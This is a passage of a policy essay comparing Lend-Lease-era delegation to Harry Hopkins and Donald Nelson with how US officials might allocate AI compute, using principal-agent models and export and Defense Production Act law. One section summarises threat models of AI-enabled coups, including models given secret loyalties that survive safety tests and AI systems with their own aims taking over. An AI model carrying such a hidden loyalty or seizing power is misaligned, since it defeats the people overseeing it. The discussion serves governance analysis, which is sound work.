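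Roosevelt's absence probably mattered more. He had discouraged the departments from planning for the end of the war, and Truman had played almost no part in foreign policy as Vice President. Truman had to approve a major change within a month of taking office. If a President leaves the rules for AI exports to private understandings with a trusted adviser, the next President could be in a similar position.

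### Donald Nelson's unused authority

*Laying Administrative Foundations* describes the demand in late 1940, before Lend-Lease became law, for a "czar" to run American defence production. Some supporters thought the work needed a single head, while others hoped Roosevelt would hand much of his responsibility to somebody more to their liking. Industrial and financial groups, usually allied with the War and Navy Departments, competed for control of the programme with groups that feared business would dominate the government.

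In January 1942 Roosevelt made Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive, chairman of a new War Production Board. On paper, Nelson had far more power than Hopkins. Roosevelt's order gave Nelson authority to direct war procurement and production, and required federal departments to follow his decisions. He could have taken over weapons buying, but he left it to the Army and Navy, which kept ordering more than the economy could produce. In the autumn of 1942 economists at the Board concluded that the production targets for 1943 were impossible. General Somervell, who ran Army supply, rejected their findings, and the services cut the targets only after a long argument.

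Nelson had good practical reasons for leaving contracts with the armed services. They already employed large staffs who knew how to buy weapons, and he would have lost time building a civilian replacement. He did use his powers over scarce materials, and American arms production grew enormously during his time at the Board. But by leaving the contracts alone he gave up his best means of making the generals listen, and Roosevelt did not support him consistently. In May 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization to settle disputes among the war agencies, including Nelson's, and chose James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, to run it from the White House.

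Hopkins, in contrast, could not legally release a truck in 1941, but officials took his wishes seriously because they assumed Roosevelt shared them. Nelson could give those officials orders, and they still resisted when they thought the President might take their side. If Congress created an official to allocate AI compute, that official might meet the same resistance from the Defense Department, or from an AI company whose chief executive could telephone the President. An adviser with no legal powers might make many of the decisions, as Hopkins did, and Congress would find it hard to hold that adviser responsible.

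Historians know about these episodes because people quarrelled over them, so the episodes are a poor guide to how often one trusted official makes a bad decision. Soviet aid also had its own rules, which did not apply to most Lend-Lease requests. The cut in Soviet aid in May 1945 came so soon after Germany's defeat and a change of President that nobody can separate the effect of Hopkins's illness from theirs. A random sample of the ordinary requests from 1941 would be better evidence, because it might show how often an official questioned a request before it reached Roosevelt.

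## What theory says about one trusted official, and how compute differs from munitions

The Lend-Lease record can't show how well a board would have run the programme in the spring of 1941, because Roosevelt never tried one. Economists and political scientists have studied delegation using mathematical models in which somebody with power can either make a decision or leave it to somebody who knows more. In these models, relying on one trusted official works well when he is much better informed than his boss and wants nearly the same things. But the arrangement can benefit a President and still harm the public, and the public has more to lose with AI compute than it did with tanks.

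### When to leave a decision to an expert

Political scientists call the person who holds a power the principal, and the person who acts for him the agent. According to the textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013), a legislature that delegates faces a trade-off between expertise and control. The agent can choose a policy better suited to the circumstances, but he may instead choose the one he prefers.

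Theorists quantify this trade-off with a simple model. Each possible result of a policy is a point on a line, with the principal's favourite at 0. The result is the policy plus a random shock that the principal can't see in advance. The shock averages zero, and its standard deviation, σ, measures its typical size. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the result and 0, so missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1.

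If the principal decides for himself, his best choice is 0, and he loses σ² on average because of the shock. An expert agent can see the shock and adjust the policy to cancel it, but he will move the result to his own preferred point, b, so the principal loses b² for certain. The principal should therefore delegate when b² is smaller than σ², that is, when the agent's bias is smaller than the principal's own uncertainty.

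*The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) gives the general rule that a principal should delegate if an informed agent would produce a better result for him than his own best uninformed choice. When several agents are equally expert, he should pick the one whose aims are closest to his own. Political scientists call this preference the ally principle, and it seems to favor someone like Hopkins, who was exceptionally close to Roosevelt.

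A President is also an agent of the public, though, and delegating can help him while hurting the public. Suppose the public's ideal is 0, the President's is 1 and the official's is 1.2, and the President's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the President decides alone, he aims at 1 but usually misses slightly, so his average loss is 0.25. The public's is 1.25, of which 1 comes from his aim and 0.25 from his misses. If he delegates to the official, the result is exactly 1.2. The President's loss falls to 0.04, but the public's rises to 1.44.

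With these positions, delegation helps the President and hurts the public when the standard deviation is between 0.2 and about 0.66. Above that range the public gains too, because a well-informed official with the wrong aims does less damage than a President who is guessing. Roosevelt's satisfaction with Hopkins is therefore weak evidence that delegating to him helped the country.

The public also can't be sure what an official wants. If his ideal is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2.2, it still averages 1.2, but the public's expected loss rises from 1.44 to 2.44. This matters for a law on AI compute, which would probably outlast the first person to hold the job. Congress might write it with one trusted candidate in mind, and two years later a new President might appoint somebody very different.

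Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined which assumptions the usual results depend on. Surprisingly few results depend on the principal's dislike of risk. Even if his loss were the distance from 0 rather than its square, an expert would be worth having as long as the expert's bias was smaller than the principal's average miss. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is equally large for every policy the principal might choose.

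That assumption is doubtful for AI. The effects of giving ten more universities access to an AI model are much easier to predict than the effects of giving everyone access. When one option is fairly predictable, a principal without expertise can choose it himself, so he needs a trusted expert less than the simple model implies.

The ally principle can fail too. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that a small reduction in the agent's bias need not help the principal when the number of possible situations is limited and the bias is moderate. The familiar results return as the number of possible situations grows.

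### How trust turns into control

In the simple model, the principal either keeps a decision or gives it away. In the spring of 1941, Roosevelt kept legal authority over nearly all the decisions, but Hopkins still influenced many of them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains how this can happen even when the principal may overrule the agent at any time.

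In their model, the principal and the agent both put effort into learning how good the possible projects are. The principal succeeds with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks the project he likes best. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves the agent's proposal, because he would risk choosing something much worse on his own. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

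Suppose a President can study 5% of requests properly and his adviser can study 90% of the rest. The President decides 5% of all requests on his own judgement, and the adviser effectively decides 85.5%, although the President signs every approval. Neither acts on the remaining 9.5%.

The mathematics also shows why trust weakens supervision. Let B be the principal's gain from his favourite project, α the fraction of that gain he can expect from the agent's favourite, and e the probability that the agent is informed. The benefit of a little more checking is then proportional to (1 − αe)B. If e and α are both 0.9, this expression equals 0.19B. If α is only 0.5, it equals 0.55B, nearly three times as much. A President with a diligent adviser who shares his aims therefore has little reason to check the adviser's work, so the mistakes they are both inclined to make are the least likely to be caught.

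An agent who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a boss who is too busy to interfere gets more initiative from his staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss always benefits from taking on more subordinates than he can comfortably supervise, because his lack of time makes his promise to leave them alone believable. Roosevelt, with about 26 requests a day in the spring of 1941, could make that promise very believably. Urgency has a similar effect because it leaves the boss less time to investigate.

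A law that reserved every decision on AI chips for the President would therefore shift control to whoever prepared his papers, because he would not have time to make every decision himself.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that a principal should formally delegate decisions that matter much more to the agent than to him, and keep those on which he can't trust the agent's preferences. Companies often let a division's managers handle purchasing, while headquarters makes the decisions that affect the rest of the firm. In his letter of August 1941, Roosevelt similarly let General Burns handle routine transfers but kept decisions about aircraft, tanks and ships for himself. Large allocations of compute can affect the armed forces, foreign policy and most industries at once, so a President would have good reason to keep those decisions too.

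An agent whose aims differ from his boss's may also keep information to himself, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. If the agent's decision is final, he can share what he knows more freely. This is an argument for giving an official some legal powers of his own, but his boss would then lose the right to correct him.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal should usually delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for his advice, provided their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto as a compromise typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an agent who expects a veto has a reason to propose what will get through, even if he knows of something better. On that reasoning, an outside veto over ordinary chip sales would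 probably do more harm than good. It would be much more valuable against an official who wanted to use AI to keep his party in power, because his conflict of interest with the public would be extreme.

### Staff who disagree, and a Congress that hears nothing

Jo models a government agency as a boss and a subordinate, whereas most theories treat it as one person. The subordinate chooses a policy, and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. The subordinate therefore moves the policy as close to his own ideal as he can without making it worth the boss's effort to intervene.

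This can reverse the ally principle. Suppose a President wants a policy of 0, the permanent staff want −1, and the agency's head loses 1 by overruling them. A head who also wants 0 will leave the staff's choice of −1 alone, because he would lose as much as he gained by correcting it. A head who wants 1 would overrule that choice. The staff know this, so they choose 0, the closest policy to their own that he won't overrule. The President therefore gets the policy he wants by appointing somebody who disagrees with him.

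Jo's model describes the Munitions Assignments Board better than one in which Hopkins simply chose the result. Hopkins could take up a dispute, but he could not reopen every decision by Somervell's ground committee. In Jo's model, disagreement between a political appointee and career staff can protect the public from both, though it slows decisions somewhat.

Congress also faces a problem that *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) calls bureaucratic drift. Suppose a majority in Congress wants policy at 0, the President wants it at 1, and they agree on a law meant to set it at 0.5. An official who wants 1.2 can move policy to 1, because the President would veto any bill to bring it back.

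Epstein and O'Halloran still defend delegation, because Congress also makes poor decisions. Members trade favours, and committees know more than the colleagues who have to vote. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress delegates where its own methods work worst, extends an official's discretion until the disadvantages of more would outweigh the benefits, and rarely if ever delegates without limits. The Lend-Lease Act mostly fits this account. Congress could hardly have voted on each shipment, and it kept control of the money and set an expiry date. A careful balance is harder to see in section 9, which let the President give his powers to any officer he chose.

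Congress also needs a way to find out when an official has gone too far. Epstein and O'Halloran describe two methods from earlier research. Congress can use "police patrols", which means holding hearings and demanding documents, or it can rely on "fire alarms", which are complaints from those the official has harmed. The second method takes less work for Congress because companies and campaign groups monitor the official.

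Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints to alert Congress, might work badly for AI compute. A company that lost an export licence would know about it, but might decide not to complain if the same official also controlled its access to computing time next month. A company that never learned that a rival had received better access would not know to complain. Congress would then hear very little, and could easily mistake this for good behaviour by the official.

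### One official or a board? An illustration

The earlier positions help compare a single official with a three-member board. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. The public's ideal is 0, the President's is 1 and the official's is 1.2. The President accepts the gap between his position and the official's because overruling the official would gain him only 0.04, which is rarely worth the trouble. The board's members disagree with each other and settle at 0.3.

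If the official decides alone, the public loses 1.2², or 1.44. If the board decides, the public loses 0.3², or 0.09, plus whatever it loses from the board's delay. The official is therefore the better choice only if the loss from delay is more than 1.35.

If there is also a 2% chance that the official misuses his powers in a way that causes the public a loss of 100, the expected loss from relying on him rises by 2, to 3.44. A loss of 100 represents something far worse than favouring the wrong customer, such as using control over AI to rig an election.

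Suppose each of the three board members has the same 2% chance of going along with such a scheme, independently of the others, and the board decides by majority. The chance that at least two agree is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, so misuse adds only about 0.12 to the board's expected loss.

| Arrangement | Loss from bias | Expected loss from misuse | Total before delay | The official is better if delay costs more than |
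| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official, misuse ignored | 1.44 | – | 1.44 | – |
| Board, misuse ignored | 0.09 | – | 0.09 | 1.35 |
| Official, 2% chance of misuse | 1.44 | 2.00 | 3.44 | – |
| Board with independent members | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.23 |
| Board that a President set on misuse can replace | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.35 |

The last row shows what happens if one person can dismiss all three members. Suppose the 2% is the chance that the President wants to misuse the powers. An obedient official would do as he was told. Independent board members would refuse, but the President could replace them with people who would comply, so the board's expected loss from misuse is 2, the same as the official's. The board would still protect against a dishonest official under an honest President, who would have no reason to remove members who said no.

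The members might also lack independence for more ordinary reasons, such as belonging to the same party, relying on the same briefing or hoping for jobs at the same company. If half of each member's 2% risk came from a cause that affected all three together, the board's expected loss from misuse would be about 1.03, and the official would be the better choice once the loss from delay exceeded 2.32.

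The illustration favors the board by assuming it is as well informed as the official. If the board's remaining uncertainty had a standard deviation of 0.5, that would add 0.25 to its expected loss. The board could easily be less informed, because each member may leave the reading to the other two. Aghion and Tirole find a similar effect among business partners, where each of several owners sharing the profit has less reason to check what the manager is doing.

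The case for a board also depends heavily on the assumed 2% chance of misuse. If the chance were 0.2%, the official would be better once the loss from delay exceeded about 1.55, not much above the threshold of 1.35 with no misuse. Nobody can measure the true probability, so people who agree on everything else in the example could still reasonably disagree about the board.

Requiring all three members to agree would make misuse even rarer, with an expected loss of less than 0.001, but one stubborn member could then delay an urgent and proper decision. Majority voting seems a better compromise for ordinary allocations, while a unanimous vote might suit the few allocations that could do enormous harm.

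### How compute differs from tanks and planes

The arithmetic is the same for weapons and compute, but the realistic numbers are very different. In the spring of 1941 Britain was at risk of defeat, so delay could have done great harm. Hopkins could have misused his influence by favouring one ally or giving away equipment that American troops needed. That would have been serious, but neither he nor Roosevelt could have used tanks shipped to Egypt against political opponents at home.

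Compute can be used at home, and most of the world's high-performance AI compute is in the United States. An official who controlled it could withhold computing time from an American company that had criticised the President, or give a friendly one early access to a better model. Roosevelt's officials had some comparable power over American firms because they controlled scarce materials. But a manufacturer who lost his steel allocation could still write speeches and investigate the government. If lawyers, journalists and political campaigns come to rely on frontier models, losing access could make it harder for them to do either.

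AI chips can also do many different jobs. An official who sent an ally 100 tanks knew roughly what the ally would do with them, whereas a single data centre can forecast the weather, write software, break into computers or monitor a population. Lend-Lease did include general goods such as wheat and machine tools, but few had uses as varied as these. An official can count a customer's chips, but to find out what the customer is using them for, he would have to monitor the work itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that such monitoring could threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets.

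A buyer whom the official refuses has few other suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods covered by the main agreement on nuclear exports has between 6 and 59. Britain and the Soviet Union made most of their own weapons during the war, but hardly any country that lost access to American-designed AI chips today could replace them with its own.

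This concentration makes it easier to enforce sensible rules. Belfield proposes that companies should be able to build up large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept safety oversight, and that countries should be able to import them only if they meet agreed standards. An official under this system would check whether a buyer had met published conditions, and would have fewer chances to reward friends. But Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute. If developers learn to build equally capable models with far fewer chips, any system of chip controls will weaken, whoever runs it.

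Suppliers can also cut off many forms of compute remotely. A developer can withdraw access to a model in minutes, whereas Washington could hardly switch off a tank that had reached Egypt. Exported chips are more like tanks, at least for now. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, but say that some of their proposals still need fundamental research.

It is safer to let an official act without prior approval if the decision can be revoked later. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at some loss. The principal steps in only when the stakes justify that loss. This would suit model access, which can be stopped with little loss. It would be much less suitable for a large export of chips, because the chips would be in a foreign data centre by the time anybody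 objected. Even with model access, cutting off a user doesn't undo what he has already done with the model.

Revocable access also gives the official more power over everyone who depends on him. An ally that had received its tanks could disagree with Washington without losing them. A company or country that rents computing time has to keep the official's goodwill for as long as it needs the service. So revocable access reduces the harm from honest mistakes, but a dishonest official could use it to put pressure on users every day.

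The largest difference is that AI can do some of the work of staff who might refuse an order. Roosevelt could approve a transfer, but the War Department had to buy, pack and ship the goods. Its officers could argue, delay, leak or resign, and Marshall's threat in January 1942 to resign changed the plan for the munitions board. In Jo's example, the staff's resistance held policy at 0 under a boss who wanted 1. If the boss replaced them with AI systems that did whatever he asked, policy would move to 1. That would be a gain if the staff were merely obstructive, but a serious loss if they were refusing to break the law.

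### Could control over AI help somebody seize power?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) broadens this concern by arguing that a person who wants to seize power illegally, even a President, needs many people to help or at least to stand aside. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and civil servants may refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove much of the need for their consent, so a very small group might succeed where it would now fail. The paper argues that this could happen even in an established democracy.

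They describe three ways it might happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. AI developers could give a system a secret loyalty that survived safety tests and took effect only after an army had started using it. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

An official in charge of allocating compute would have the most influence over exclusive access. He could give the President's circle a much more capable model than Congress, the courts or the states had, and deny the best systems to people who might detect a plot. His job wouldn't by itself let him build secret loyalties into a model, and he would still need somebody to run the chips. But if he also controlled which systems the armed forces could use, he would have several of the powers a plot would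 need.

*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that solving AI's technical safety problems would not remove this danger. If AI reliably does what its operators want, much depends on who they are. The essay warns of states that no longer answer to their citizens and could last longer than earlier dictatorships because their rulers would need fewer people.

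The argument has several weak points. It requires AI that can replace officials and soldiers, which is much harder to achieve than AI that helps them. Hacking and propaganda need only computers, but holding a capital city against an angry population would probably take people or large numbers of robots. A group that relied on AI too early might still have to contend with the army it had tried to bypass.

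The AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup. Developers can train models to reject such orders, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules and checks of this kind. This training would be a real obstacle for an official who had only the ordinary version of a model, but less of one for an official who could order the developer to retrain it. It is therefore safer for different people to hold the power to allocate a model and the power to change it.

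The plotters could also lose control of the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, which would make it much easier for AI systems with aims of their own to take over. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a coup attempt more dangerous for everyone else, because a reckless plotter could bring about an outcome that even he didn't want.

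The most practical objection is that keeping government out would leave power with the few companies that already own much of the compute and build the best models. One of their executives might also misuse them. An official who made companies share access with universities, state governments and rival firms could reduce that danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing frontier systems among several institutions and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one company or one state.

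These remedies need somebody with authority to carry them out. But a leader who fears that his rivals will misuse AI may decide it is safest to put his own allies in charge of it, and he could call this a precaution against a coup. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a sincere precaution from the first step of a coup. The leader's sincerity would matter less if the authority were divided among people whom no single leader appoints.

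No country has yet experienced a coup of this kind, so there is no record for estimating how likely one is. The argument is persuasive about the size of the possible harm, but much less so about its probability. That is still enough to matter to the choice between an official and a board, because in the illustration, misuse with a harm of 100 would outweigh all of the official's ordinary bias if its probability were above 1.44%.

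### The case for putting one person in charge

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* in 1788 that one person can act more quickly and secretly than a council, and that people can more easily tell whom to blame when one person decides. Supporters of putting a single official in charge of AI compute could make the same three points.

Speed is sometimes decisive. If a new model turned out to be able to break into hospital computers, an official could restrict access within the hour, while a board might still be trying to reach its members. Delay could also do harm if an ally under attack needed AI systems to defend its networks. In such cases, the harm from waiting could easily exceed 3.23 in the units of the illustration. But most allocations are not emergencies. Customers wait months for chips, and a new data centre takes years, so a few days of discussion would add little delay. An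 official could have temporary power to act in an emergency without making the final decision on every sale.

Secrecy matters when open discussion would reveal a weakness before anybody could repair it, or show a rival which countries were about to receive chips. Each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. Still, replacing one official with a board of three adds few people compared with the number of staff who would have to know anyway. The Munitions Assignments Board divided up weapons in wartime with seven people taking part. Secrecy also means that the people an official harms may never find out, so nobody reports the harm.

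The argument about responsibility is the most serious of the three. In a law review article, Kagan (2001) argues that presidential control of government agencies makes government more effective and more accountable than the alternatives. Voters can punish a President for what his officials do, but they can't vote out a career official or a member of an independent board. Three people who share a decision can each blame the other two. A board might also protect an industry's interests for years without most voters learning its members' names.

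Kagan's argument works best for decisions whose results people can see and whose harm a later President can undo. Voters may notice a rise in the price of computing time and blame the President, but they are much less likely to notice that one company received a model three months before its competitors. The threat of defeat is also weaker in a President's second term, because he can't stand again. And an official who used AI to interfere with an election would be attacking the means by which voters hold him responsible.

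Clear responsibility also doesn't guarantee careful judgement. Truman was clearly responsible for cutting Soviet aid in May 1945, since he signed the memorandum, but he hadn't read it.

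## What the law now allows one official to decide

No American statute gives one official control over all compute. Laws covering parts of it let the Secretary of Commerce decide a good deal about who gets American chips abroad and help put defence customers first at home. A presidential adviser who holds no office could not lawfully make those decisions himself, but he could tell the Secretary what the President wanted.

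### Export licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law on sending chips abroad. Congress gave the basic power to the President and had the Secretary of Commerce exercise it for him, in consultation with other departments. Through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Secretary decides which items need a licence for which destinations, and grants or refuses each licence. The Under Secretary who heads BIS needs Senate confirmation. The Act has no expiry date and forbids the department to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

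The Secretary can't normally settle a disputed sale alone. Under an executive order that President Clinton issued in 1995, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any licence application. If they disagree with the result, they can appeal through committees of officials to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President, all within 90 days. This process is closer to the Munitions Assignments Board than to Hopkins at his card table. But Congress did not write these steps into the statute, so a President could change them with another order.

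Commerce also has a quicker route, the "is informed" letter. BIS can send one to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these private letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, usually to cover dealings with specific customers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy.

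A company that loses a licence has little chance in court. Businesses usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn an arbitrary or poorly reasoned decision. The 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from that review. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside his legal powers. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second argument to "a Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds.

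### Whether using a model counts as an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

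The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to demand licences by letter. Neither fits the case well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that section 744.22 covers military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, such as Russia and China. Commerce applied it to all foreigners and did not say which military-intelligence uses it feared. Under section 4817, several departments identify sensitive technologies together, so it is an awkward basis for a letter that Kessler says had no interagency review.

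A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, that would probably count as an export. An ordinary user only sends a question and gets an answer. According to the Harvard essay, BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

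Commerce could reply that foreign developers can extract much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some dangerous answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreigner. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, because export controls had not traditionally covered it.

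The case against Commerce's reading is strong, but it did not help Anthropic much. The company pulled the models within hours. A firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and a week later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That may have left the court with nothing to decide. An official can achieve a lot with a doubtful legal power if the company it is used against loses customers every day and a judge needs months to rule.

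The settlement also left other developers without guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. In *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation complains that the two sides negotiated through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Courts might eventually require a clearer legal basis for such orders. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if judges apply this doctrine to AI, only a new statute will give the government a lasting power to restrict frontier models.

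### Priority orders at home

The Defense Production Act of 1950 covers American production, much as the Vinson Priorities Act did in 1941. Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign countries.

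If the Defense Department needs 10,000 AI chips and a cloud company is ahead of it in the queue, the government can give the department's order a priority rating, which requires the seller to fill it first. Title I also covers services, so officials could probably use a rated order to get computing time from a data centre. They could also use rated orders to supply an ally. That would be the closest thing in current law to a Lend-Lease shipment, except that the government would need money from Congress.

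The President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, not for a single rated order.

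The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country during the pandemic. AI chips are scarce enough to make the first finding plausible. The finding about disruption would be harder to justify while the armed forces need only a small part of Nvidia's output, because they could get those chips through rated orders without much hardship for anyone else. It would be easy to justify if a war destroyed chip factories in Taiwan.

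President Obama divided the Title I powers among several departments in Executive Order 13603 of 2012. Commerce received authority over everything not assigned to another department, including computer chips, but the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security decide which programmes count as national defence. To control the civilian market, Commerce must send its findings to the President through his national security and homeland security advisers, neither of whom the Senate confirms. They would handle the papers just before the President signed, as Hopkins did in 1941.

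Title I is in force but is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap spending act (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the act 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it in early September. In October, Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reported that Trump had since used the Defense Production Act to boost oil production.

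A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would restrain a President less than it seems to, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

### What these laws do not cover

Neither law gives an official general power to decide which Americans may use a frontier model. Serving an American customer in Ohio is not an export. A priority rating puts a defence customer ahead of him, but the developer does not need permission to serve him. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so an official could not use the Act to confiscate a data centre and give it to somebody else.

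Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and help it choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress argues that the order still amounts to licensing, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later.

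The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports it on this point. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. A developer that refuses a request therefore has to consider how an "is informed" letter would harm it. The Center gives the example of an administration secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but the administration has not published the framework.

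### Why an adviser could not hold these powers himself

Section 9 of the Lend-Lease Act let Roosevelt act through any officer he chose. The general law on presidential delegation is now stricter. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code, which dates from the early 1950s, lets a President delegate his statutory functions to the head of a department or agency, or to another official there whose post requires Senate confirmation. He has to do it in writing and publish it in the Federal Register. He can take the functions back at any time, and he stays responsible for how the official carries them out.

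Section 301 does not completely rule out a different choice, because the next section of the same law preserves any other right to delegate that the President already had, and Congress could copy the 1941 wording into a new law on compute. The Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government may appoint officers, is a firmer obstacle. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. An official with the final say on chip exports would surely qualify. He would need Senate confirmation if he answered only to the President, but if he worked under a confirmed official who could overrule him, Congress could let the President or a department head appoint him without a Senate vote.

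A President could still give someone the advisory job that Hopkins had in 1941, but the legal question is harder when the adviser seems to be giving the orders.

Courts considered this in 2025, when Elon Musk, officially a presidential adviser, was associated with a campaign to cut government agencies. In March Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably exercised an officer's power without a proper appointment when he took part in shutting down the foreign aid agency USAID. Ten days later an appeals court suspended the order. It thought the evidence suggested that agency officials had approved the decisions and that Musk had acted as an adviser. In May Judge Tanya Chutkan in Washington allowed a group of states to go ahead with a similar case. She reasoned that a President could not avoid the Appointments Clause just by calling someone an adviser. All three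 rulings came before any trial.

Under the appeals court's approach, an adviser is fairly safe from legal challenge if he persuades the Commerce Secretary to sign a letter, but not if he sends it himself. A challenger would have to show that the Secretary's signature was only a formality, and the best evidence would be inside the White House. The Freedom of Information Act would be little help, since it does not cover staff whose only function is to "advise and assist" the President, the phrase Roosevelt used for Hopkins. White House advisers also often decline to testify before Congress, whereas Kessler had to face questions about the Anthropic letter.

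Trump has not put a single official like Hopkins in charge of AI, at least formally. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead his new AI task force. Both offices normally require Senate confirmation. But neither carries the power to grant an export licence, so the two officials would still need the Commerce Department to act.

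### Why a majority of Congress can no longer end the power

In 1941 Congress reserved the right to end the Lend-Lease powers by concurrent resolution, which Roosevelt could not have vetoed. Such a clause would be invalid now. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a law that let one house of Congress reverse an official's decision not to deport somebody. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and sending it to the President to sign or veto. Two weeks later the Court upheld a lower court's decision against a similar clause that required a vote of both houses.

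Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but if the President vetoes it, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override, 38 votes short. Under the rule in the Lend-Lease Act, the original votes of the two houses would have ended the emergency. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on AI models, but after *Chadha* such an attempt would usually fail if the President supported the restriction.

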